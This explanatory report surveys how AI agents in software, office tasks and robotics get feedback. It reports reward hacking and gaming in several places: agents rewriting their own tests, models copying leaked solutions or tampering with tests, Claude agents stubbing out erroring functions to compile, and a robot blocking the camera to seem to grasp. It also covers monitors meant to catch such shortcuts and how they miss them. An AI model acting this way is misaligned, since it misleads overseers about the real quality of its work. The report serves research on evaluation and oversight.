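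Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a useful program but still passes its own easy tests, so it gets no signal to keep looking. Most of the Pong programs failed this way. In *failure to retain*, the agent finds a good program but removes the good behaviour in later edits. In one run on Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in play, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a true score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its test pass rate stayed nearly perfect throughout. This can happen without deliberate cheating. When a model rewrites a program on a mistaken assumption and updates the tests to match, the tests contain the same assumption and cannot expose it.

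An obvious remedy is to demand better tests. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that only let the agent make its tests stricter, and another that required each program to beat a trivial baseline. They compared these rules with a hidden audit they designed. The table gives the average true score on Breakout over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5.

| Model | No protection | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial baseline | Hidden audit | Hidden audit with scores revealed |
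|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Each of the two rules for better tests did worse than no protection for four of the six models. Making a test stricter does not make the situation it tests more representative, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the program it replaces. Neither rule compares the new program with the old one under conditions that the agent did not choose.

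### A hidden audit that answers with one bit

The hidden audit, which Guo and colleagues call the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), makes this comparison. Before an update takes effect, the system plays hidden games with both the old and new programs. It accepts the new program unless it scores lower than the old one by more than a small margin, which allows for noise. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its update. After a rejection, the system keeps both the old program and the old tests. The agent can still write tests and use them to find bugs, but its tests no longer determine which program it deploys.

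All six models did better on Breakout with the audit than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash improved most, from 7.9 to 30.0. But each condition had only three runs, and the results varied a lot. Doubao's best and worst runs with the audit were 52 points apart, so its rise from 19.1 to 35.1 could easily be chance. Gemini's gain was larger than the spread between its runs. In 12 comparisons on three other games, the audit improved the score in nine, made no difference in two and slightly lowered it in one. Both ties were on Pong, where the programs stayed at −21, so the agents had not found a good program for the audit to protect.

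Some of the gain came from being able to restore an earlier version. The main experiment did not give every condition the same number of proposed updates, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that did, using four of the models. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests determined whether each update was kept, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The agent's own tests, combined with the ability to restore an earlier version, therefore achieved about four-fifths of the audit's gain. In the main experiment, the same combination had beaten no protection for only two of the five models that finished in time. The evidence that an agent needs some protection against overwriting good work is thus stronger than the evidence that the protection has to be external. Still, the agent's own tests protect its work only if they sometimes reject an update. MiniMax's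 tests rejected none, while the audit rejected eight, although MiniMax's program stayed poor in both cases.

The audit was less useful when it revealed its scores after a rejection. Five of the six models did worse than with a plain pass-or-fail verdict, and Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model given the scores can start to optimise them, which turns the audit into another proxy. Most models did worse, but with three runs each, the size of the effect is uncertain. Even pass-or-fail verdicts reveal something about the audit if an agent collects enough of them.

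The audit can also be wrong, because it uses only a sample of games. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit. These rejections prevented further damage, but the system had already discarded the better program and had no way to detect the error. The final score of 13.8 was still slightly higher than the unprotected run's 12.2.

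### Acting to find out

An agent can learn things by acting that it could not learn by rereading its work, but a test adds useful evidence only if its result could differ when the agent's assumption is false. The Atari agents ran tests in every round and still gave high scores to programs that played worse than random.

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system around this kind of testing. An Actor carries out an office task, such as updating customer records or preparing a budget, and an Evaluator uses tools to inspect the result. At first, the Evaluator checked only the labels and headings in a budget workbook. A later version read the individual cells and recalculated the totals. The system also uses the Evaluator's findings to revise the instructions for both parts, without changing the underlying model.

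The system never receives a benchmark score or a correct answer, which Lin and colleagues describe as working "without external feedback". As defined at the start of this report, though, feedback signals include the workbook's cells and the state of the customer database, which are incomplete but come from outside the model.

| | AutomationBench (600 workflow tasks), tasks passed | τ³ Banking (97 tasks), tasks passed | GDPval (133 selected professional tasks), average quality |
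|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best competing method without scores | 33.7% | 45.4% | 80.1% |
| *Verify by Doing* without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| *Verify by Doing* | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Search guided by the true scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Active inspection raised the results by 2 to 3.5 points on all three sets of tasks, not much more than the variation between the three runs. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from making several attempts and revising the instructions. The version without active inspection could still read the Actor's record of the task, including how the software had responded, so the difference measures only the value of extra observations. It probably understates what an agent would lose if it could see no results at all.

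In one marketing task, the Actor missed a way to retrieve a contact sheet, but the Evaluator found it by inspection. The system turned this discovery into an instruction for the Actor and a check on future claims that something was unavailable. The Actor then completed the distribution. Inspection also helped the Evaluator choose between finished attempts. When Lin and colleagues gave it a fixed set of six outputs per task, the revised Evaluator chose a passing output 4.6 percentage points more often than the initial version did.

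Extra observations do not guarantee a correct conclusion. In a finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's save time for a business date and chose a wrong answer. The Actor and the Evaluator run on the same model, so they may misread evidence in the same way. The method also needs a task that the agent can inspect and repeat, so it would be hard to use where actions cannot be undone or where effects appear weeks later, as with bounced payments.

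### Drawing lessons from failure without a verdict

An agent might also try to use what it learns from one task on the next. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They gave each model tasks in simulated homes, online shops, websites and customer service that it had already failed three times. The agents could see error messages and the results of their actions, but weren't told whether they had succeeded. After each failure, the agents wrote lessons for future use as notes, written skills or changes to their instructions.

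With these lessons, the agents sometimes completed tasks that they had previously failed. On the four websites, between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of such retries succeeded. On new tasks, however, most agents improved little, and some got worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score for online shopping fell from 31 to 24 out of 100. Extending the household experiment to 800 tasks did not change the pattern. These results are compatible with the gains in *Verify by Doing*, which tested repair within a task. Lin and colleagues' system deletes its revised instructions after each task, so the paper did not test learning across tasks.

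The agents often misread their failures. One had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It opened ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while searching for the lamp. It recorded the lesson that its thorough search had been successful, and that future agents should finish one type of container before trying another. Human reviewers found this kind of error, where an agent credits behaviour that contributed to the failure, in 30 per cent of the updates that Qwen3.5-27B made to its instructions in the household tasks, and in 21 per cent of those that GPT-5.6 Sol made. A more capable model makes better use of the same observations, but still makes many mistakes when it isn't told whether it succeeded.

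Correct lessons did not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked, in four of five comparisons final scores on new tasks were no better than with no lessons. Many lessons were true but applied only to the task they came from. One of the three learning methods, SkillOpt, had a safeguard similar to SEAL's. It kept a new lesson only if the lesson improved results on separate validation tasks, and the agent never saw the scores. With SkillOpt, performance on new tasks fluctuated less but mostly improved little. One exception was Qwen3.5-27B, whose shopping score rose from 22 to 32.

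Zhao and colleagues then relaxed the restrictions one at a time. The agents did a little better when they were given the official verdict, with details of the requirements they had missed, or when they could return to a failed task for ten more steps to investigate. Letting them learn from successful attempts helped considerably more. An agent can learn from a verdict that its attempt failed, and may find out why by investigating further, but a successful attempt also contains a complete sequence of actions that works. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the successful attempts came from tasks that the agent had already solved three times, which were therefore easier, and the researchers had used the hidden verdicts to choose them.

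## Software: what tests show and what they miss

Few fields give an agent as much feedback as software, where developers automated much of the checking long before agents began to write code. A *compiler*, the program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Many languages also use *types*, which declare what kind of data each part of a program accepts. The compiler can then reject checkout code that sends the payment company a customer's name instead of a price. Compilers and test suites return results in seconds or minutes, and usually give the same result for the same code. If an attempt fails, the agent can easily restore the old files and try again.

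Researchers also use tests to compare agents. SWE-bench is a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks, built from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed. When it finishes, hidden tests from the human developers' own fix check whether the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that experts judged fair after reviewing 1,699.

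All these tools check only what someone has written in a form a computer can run, and several things that matter to a program's owner are rarely written that way.

### Qualities that tests rarely show

One of them is *maintainability*, which is how easily people or agents can change the code later. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes asking agents to add support for a second service, GitLab, to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows the status of a team's automated software builds. Some requests to GitLab need an access token and others don't, but one agent wrote functions that always required one. When a later step had no token to give, the compiler reported an error. The right fix was to mark the token as optional by adding a question mark to the function's declaration. Instead, the agent passed an empty piece of text whenever there was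 no token. The error disappeared and the program worked, but anyone who used these functions later would have to know that empty text meant "no token".

Both repairs compile, so the compiler's feedback could not show the agent which was better. Doernenburg also found that agents wrote new versions of code that already existed elsewhere in the program, often leaving out part of what the original did. He calls his account an anecdote, and the models he used, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, are old. Sonnet 4.5 needed less guidance and wrote better code, though he still did not consider that code high quality.

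Security is hard to test because an attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought to test. The shop's tests might show that a hundred ordinary orders go through correctly, but they show little about how the program handles an order with a negative quantity unless someone included one. Some tools automatically generate large numbers of strange inputs, which helps find crashes. They are less useful for finding errors that don't crash the program, such as one that gives an attacker a refund.

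Tests also tend to run on small amounts of data. If the checkout reads every past order to find a customer's discount, the search might take a hundredth of a second in a test database with a thousand orders, but at that rate it would take 100 seconds with ten million.

Faults in concurrent programs depend on timing. Suppose two customers buy the last lamp at the same moment, and both copies of the checkout program read "one left" before either records a sale. The shop then sells a lamp it does not have. If this happens once in 100,000 orders, a test run of 1,000 orders has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while a shop with 50,000 orders a day will have it happen every other day on average.

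A test compares the program with what its author intended, but the author may have misjudged what customers or the owner wanted. No test of the checkout can show, for example, whether the shop should let customers combine a discount code with a gift card.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured part of this gap. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The patches were for three of the SWE-bench projects, and all but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

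The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR treats this as the highest rate that a good set of patches could achieve, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted therefore scores 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

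The adjustment is rough, because it assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as good patches from people, and because the 68 per cent comes from a sample of only 47, which makes it uncertain by about 13 points either way. But the gap is 35 points with no adjustment, and would still be more than 15 points if the true rate for human patches were 55 per cent.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the reported problem. The tests were supposed to catch the last two, but they never measured code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, test scores clearly improved, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, because more patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality.

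METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers' review was incomplete because they could not run the projects' automatic checks on the old code. They also ignored the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, and this favoured the agents.

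### Benchmarks with faulty tests

Reviewing patches that passed can reveal false acceptances, but finding false rejections requires reviewing the failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation. For instance, one set of tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

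OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, no honest agent could score above 84 per cent. In that case, real progress could have raised the best published score at the time, 80.9 per cent, by only about three percentage points.

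Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, which named the feature that the tests required. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, presumably because the projects are public and were in the training data. A pass on a faulty test can therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill, even if the agent does nothing improper during the task.

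OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken (27 per cent of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34 per cent). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit on the forum LessWrong, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks could not be solved.

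If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80 per cent must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. Some of these passes could be incomplete fixes. The engineers named tests that cover too little as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the supervised agents did so in 4.1 per cent. The agents may therefore be worse at noticing this fault, though the engineers also reported more faults of other kinds.

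### When agents look for the answer

Another weakness is that somebody has already solved every task in these benchmarks, and a copied solution passes the tests as well as an original one does. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

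In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for the answer even when there is none to find. He gave eight models and a baseline model, Claude Opus 4.8, 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. The tasks did not come from a public benchmark, and Gui had removed the real solutions from the projects' files and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for a solution, usually after working on the problem and getting stuck. More models tended to search on the harder tasks, and none searched on two of the easiest. Claude Opus 4.8 did only one thing on Gui's list of suspicious actions, and he counts it as ordinary engineering.

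These were only attempts, so they don't show how much the actions would have raised the models' scores. Some of the actions can also have an innocent purpose. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that contained the answers by mistake. This is plausible, but he did not compare models with known differences in training.

The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, studied what training does to such habits in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They argue that a good reward must be cheap to produce, reflect what people want, and stay reliable while a model optimises it. They say existing checkers usually meet two of these three requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what people want. Models that act as judges cover more but are easier to fool, and human experts cost too much to use at scale. The team's own results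 suggest that tests are easier to exploit than they claim.

Researchers trained a model called Qwen-Turbo on tasks from real software projects and rewarded it for passing the tests. Before training, they removed later versions of the code from the project histories and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Of the training attempts they analysed, 60 per cent passed. The model retrieved a published solution in only 4.3 per cent of attempts, but 72 per cent of those passed. Attempts in which it tampered with the tests passed less often than average. Training on test results would therefore tend to encourage copying more than tampering.

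The Qwen team then added a monitor that checks the full record of each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns. When an attempt matches a pattern, the model receives a lower reward. A second agent regularly reviews new attempts and adds any new tricks it finds to the list. The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, then tested both on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the average share of attempts.

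| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering the monitor ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (sum of the previous two rows) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at test results would choose the model trained without the monitor. On SWE-bench Verified, it passed 78 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for the model trained with the monitor, but more than half of its passes triggered the monitor. During its training, the total pass rate could stay high or rise while clean passes, which didn't trigger the monitor, fell sharply near the end. This is direct evidence that optimising a proxy can make quality worse, if clean passes are a fair measure of quality. It doesn't show that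 the model had lost the ability to solve the tasks, because a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out.

A pass counts as "clean" if the monitor does not flag it, so whether clean passes are a fair measure depends on the monitor. It misses shortcuts that are not on the list and flags honest work that resembles a shortcut. It was also used to train one of the two models it later helped to score, so that model had been trained not to trigger it. That model's clean passes rose by 20 points, but we cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the rise came from honest solutions and how much from shortcuts the monitor missed. The regular search for new tricks makes large-scale evasion less likely. A stronger test would use reviewers who had no part in building the monitor, or an environment that, like Gui's, contains no answers. Even an honest pass shows only that a patch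 satisfies the tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected many such patches.

The Qwen team also tried to remove faulty tasks before training. Some task descriptions referred to private conversations that the agent could not read, and some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks that it usually solved. Removing the faulty tasks improved the trained model's results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. A developer who chose unsolved tasks for training because they seemed the most challenging would therefore include many from which the model learns nothing useful.

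### Judges that read a web page and judges that use it

Tests are less useful for web pages, because a page can load without errors and still have a menu that won't open or text that nobody can read. The Qwen team therefore used other models as judges when training a model to build web pages, and compared three kinds of judge. Two were static judges, which assessed a page from material such as screenshots and source code without operating it.

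The interactive judge evaluated the page in use. A model first listed actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A real browser carried them out and recorded what happened, and the judge scored the recording against a checklist.

With the static judges, the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code for styling and behaviour. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model's test scores were higher in the end. This is likely because a judge that only reads the code can see that it describes an animation but not whether the animation works, so extra code looks like extra features. When the judge watches the page, code with no visible effect adds much less to the score.

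A static judge had looked reliable on pages from models that had not been trained against it. When the team used one to rank eight models on 671 web tasks, its rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.81 to 0.91. It agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons, though the treatment of ties may explain some of that. Random errors in individual comparisons cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a preference for long code does not, and a model trained against the judge can exploit it.

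The interactive judge has gaps too. It receives the source code as well as the recording, so the code's length could influence it. It also plans every click before seeing the result of the first, so it can miss a fault that appears only after something unexpected. There is some evidence that training on the judge's choices leads to pages that people rate more highly. The team had a model build four versions of each page, used the judge to pick which ones to train on, and found that the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the same model before this extra training, so the result doesn't show whether a static judge would have done worse.

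### A picture that shows the fault but not its cause

A judge who uses the finished product can often tell that something is wrong but not why. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, studied this with Blender, a 3D graphics program. A coding agent had to write a script to place two or three trees and one or two cars around a house. A person looked at each picture and described what was wrong, but never read the code. A scene was a full success only if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and did not overlap another object.

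The agent worked from three sets of instructions. The first gave only the general goal, the second added numerical limits, and the third described the method to use. The agent made ten attempts with each set, in two rounds of five, and kept the pieces of code that had worked between rounds. None of the 30 attempts fully succeeded. The agent usually met most of the requirements, but in every attempt it failed to avoid collisions.

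In the third group, the agent went back and forth between two faults. Its instructions were to check each new object for collisions with "all mesh objects in the scene". The ground is also an object, and trees and cars have to touch it, so the check rejected every position until the program timed out. The picture showed a house with no trees or cars. After the evaluator reported the missing objects, the agent rewrote the placement code to leave the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, but they overlapped with the house. The evaluator reported the overlap, the agent put every object back into the check, and the trees and cars disappeared again.

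Both comments were accurate, so a more reliable evaluator would not have helped. A person could tell from the picture whether a scene was good or bad, which is enough to accept or reject the work. But the agent needed to know what to change, and many different mistakes in the code could have produced the same picture. The correct solution was to check for collisions with the house but not with the ground, and neither comment mentioned the ground.

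Wang and Wang then ran three new trials with one extra instruction, to leave the ground out of the collision check. All three reached a successful scene within three rounds, so the agent could write the code once it had this instruction.

The study is small, with one task, one evaluator and one family of models (Claude). The comparison is uneven, because the first three groups stopped after two rounds and the later trials had up to three. In the third group, the extra instruction partly corrected a misleading one, although the first two groups had failed without the misleading instruction. Most importantly, the extra instruction supplied the solution rather than a better way to find it. Wang and Wang suggest showing the agent and the evaluator some of what happens while the program runs, such as failed placements and time limits, but they did not test this. A log line such as "tree 1 rejected: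 touches ground" would probably have been enough. An agent can often add such a log itself. Ordinary error messages do something similar, which is one reason agents do better with code that reports its failures clearly.

### A large port with a thorough test suite

Almost everything favoured the agents that translated Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used Claude in May 2026 to translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He had expected a small team to need a full year to translate the original 535,496 lines of code, but the agents took 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is not an independent account.

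The team translated Bun from Zig to Rust to get better feedback. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and Bun kept crashing because it used memory it had already released. The team ran a memory checker on every change and fed the program random inputs around the clock, but users still ran into these faults, along with others that depended on timing. In Rust, many of the memory mistakes are compiler errors, so a programmer or an agent learns about them before the code runs instead of when it crashes on a user's computer.

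The translation was also unusually easy to check. The old program defined the right behaviour, so nobody had to decide what users wanted. Its test suite made about a million checks, and the tests were in TypeScript, which neither version was written in, so they worked on both. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor, because it let agents do much of the translation automatically. The first full attempt to compile the new code produced about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

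The agents still found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The reviewers were other copies of Claude that saw the changed code but not the reasoning behind it. They caught several memory faults that the compiler had accepted. In one, the program freed memory that another part of the system was still waiting to use, and would later have freed it again.

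According to Anthropic, the new version passed every existing test before it replaced the old one. Nineteen new faults emerged afterwards, and the team has fixed them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version since June. Willison checked his own copy and found signs that this was true. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the change.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a program this size, though it includes only those that somebody found. The result fits Brooker's prediction that agents will find well-specified systems software easier than people expect. But Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when they went wrong, so the port is weak evidence about agents that work unattended. A translation also starts with a complete example of what the finished program should do, unlike a new feature.

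Most development work lacks that advantage, and models with high test scores have not always made it faster. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, when the best models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Those tools are now well out of date. METR suggests that the later study with maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since much of the code that passes a benchmark would still have needed work before maintainers accepted it.

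## Robots: sensors, simulators and success detectors

A robot arm moves a peg to a hole in 25 small steps, and each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Without feedback, the arm ends about 10 mm off, because independent errors partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps (√25 × 2 = 10). If a camera measures the arm's position after every step and the next command corrects the measured error, only the last step's error remains, about 2 mm. If the camera measures only after every fifth step, the combined error of the last five steps remains, about 4.5 mm.

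Now suppose someone knocks the camera, so that every reading is wrong by 5 mm in the same direction. The arm corrects until the reading shows no error, and settles 5 mm from the hole. The reading is as steady as before, so the fault can't be detected from it. Including the last step's error, the arm typically misses by 5.4 mm, so on a move of seven steps or fewer it would be more accurate without the camera. The information bound on control depends only on the number of bits, so it does not reflect this fault. A feedback loop removes only the errors its sensor shows, so the arm needs other evidence, such as the feel of the hole's edge, to find the offset.

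### One look or many

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Google researchers measured how much visual feedback helps a real robot arm pick objects out of a bin. They collected over 800,000 grasp attempts from 14 arms, which took about 3,000 robot-hours according to Google's *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016). They used these attempts to train a network that predicts from a camera picture whether a given movement will lead to a successful grasp. In the closed-loop version, the arm kept taking pictures and choosing its next movement. The open-loop version used the same network and training data, but the arm took one picture, chose the most promising spot and went there.

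In 100 attempts to grasp new objects, the open-loop arm failed 43 per cent of the time and the closed-loop arm 20 per cent. When the arms had to empty the bin, and so could not keep picking up the easy objects, the open-loop arm failed 34 per cent of the time over the first 30 grasps and the closed-loop arm 18 per cent.

Some of the difference came from objects that moved during the attempt, and some probably came from calibration. The open-loop arm had to convert a position in the picture into a position in the room, which exposed it to errors from a misaligned camera. The closed-loop arm needed no calibration because its camera showed the gripper and the object in the same picture, and an offset shifts both.

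### How many actions to take before looking again

Many current robot policies fall between these two versions. They predict a batch of actions from each camera picture, carry out some of them without checking the camera, and then predict again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading systems go as long as half a second to a second between checks. Success usually peaks at an intermediate interval, and robots that check after every action often do poorly, even though the peg example suggests that shorter intervals should be better.

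Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited memory. These policies learn by imitating people, but most receive only the last one or two pictures. A person who pauses to line up a gear knows how long they have paused, but a robot can't work that out from two nearly identical pictures, so it may start the pause again each time it looks. In simulation, such robots hovered over a table leg and repeated the alignment movements without ever picking it up. Carrying out a longer batch of actions before looking again gets the robot past the pause.

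To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the human demonstrators with programs whose actions depended only on what the robot could also see. Looking again after every action, or nearly every one, then worked best in all four simulated tasks. When they added hidden pauses and repeated alignments to one of these programs, longer batches of actions worked better again. They also tried giving the policy more memory, in simulation and on two real tasks in which two robot arms had to tip a single pill out of a bottle or slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the slip.

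| Task | Pictures in memory | Looks after 2 actions | Looks after 4 actions | Looks after 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

Each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The best result was 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 70 to 97, so no single comparison is reliable. But the same reversal appeared in both real tasks and in the simulations. More memory also requires more data, which is probably why 12 pictures did worse than eight. With only 100 demonstrations, even a policy that had imitated the simple program did best with batches of four actions.

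A robot's plan goes out of date faster when objects move. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), an arm had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt. The fast belt moved at 5 cm a second, so the cube travelled 2.5 cm in the half-second that ten actions take. Looking more often helped only if the new plan arrived in time. Some policies stopped the arm after each batch of actions to calculate the next, so looking more often made the arm wait more. With batches of ten, these policies succeeded in 20 per cent of trials, and policies that calculated the next batch while the arm was moving succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent.

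The best batch length differed even between two versions of the same policy. An early version did best with five actions per look (71 per cent success) and a later one with 15 (67 per cent). The later version barely moved during the first few actions of each batch, so if it looked again too soon, it saw almost the same scene and repeated the slow start. Li and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, since they ran only 15 to 20 real trials per setting.

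Some methods vary the length of each stretch of actions. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) describes one that uses long stretches when the robot is moving freely and short ones when the gripper is grasping or placing something. *PACE* (2026) tried every fixed length from 1 to 50 actions on six tasks and found that the best length varied a lot between tasks. Its method, which chooses a length for each batch, beat a fixed length equal to its average on all six. On one task, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the fixed length.

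Li and colleagues had less success with a method that takes a new picture whenever the policy is uncertain, which never beat the best fixed length. A policy may be uncertain because several movements are equally good, and then a new picture does not help. It may also be confident just before the cube moves out of reach.

### A hand that only seemed to grasp

Training a robot to grasp from hundreds of thousands of attempts requires an automatic way to decide which attempts succeeded. Google's first rule counted a grasp as successful if the gripper's fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This rule often missed thin objects, so the researchers added a drop test. The robot photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and photographed the bin again. If the pictures differed, the grasp counted as a success. Both rules are proxies, but a robot can hardly pass the drop test with an empty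 gripper.

A proxy that depends on how a scene looks can be easier to satisfy than the real goal. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, people watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and chose the better clip. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the robots trained against it. About 900 choices were enough to teach one robot a backflip. But another robot, whose task was to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

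The clips gave the evaluators too little information about depth to see the gap between hand and object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This corrected the sensor and left the training method alone. (Partial views mislead raters of other kinds of work too.)

### How models learn to judge robots, and how often they are wrong

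Developers now often replace the human evaluator with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input. Some assess a finished attempt, while others estimate progress throughout, so that a robot in training gets a reward at every moment.

Training the second kind requires videos with a progress label for each moment, including videos of poor attempts. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) produced these labels in two ways. In simulation, they inserted random movements into good demonstrations and calculated progress from the distances between the gripper and the object and between the object and its goal. For real videos, which lack these measurements, they used time. A frame halfway through a good demonstration counted as 50 per cent progress, and playing part of the video backwards showed progress being lost. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters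 on about 41,000 videos to describe what had changed and estimate progress.

Both labels are also proxies. Progress measured by elapsed time increases even while a demonstrator hesitates, and a plug can be a millimetre from its socket without being connected.

Current detectors do worst on contact of this kind. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Twelve of the sources used real robots, and most of the failures were not staged. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes a detector accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77 per cent on average. No detector scored above 60 per cent on assembly tasks where success depends on whether parts have made contact.

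Suppose a detector accepts 77 per cent of successes and 23 per cent of failures. If the robot succeeds one time in five, only 46 per cent of the accepted attempts are successes. Real detectors may be worse, because a close study of one of the strongest found that it tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 60 per cent of a small set of attempts that had all failed.

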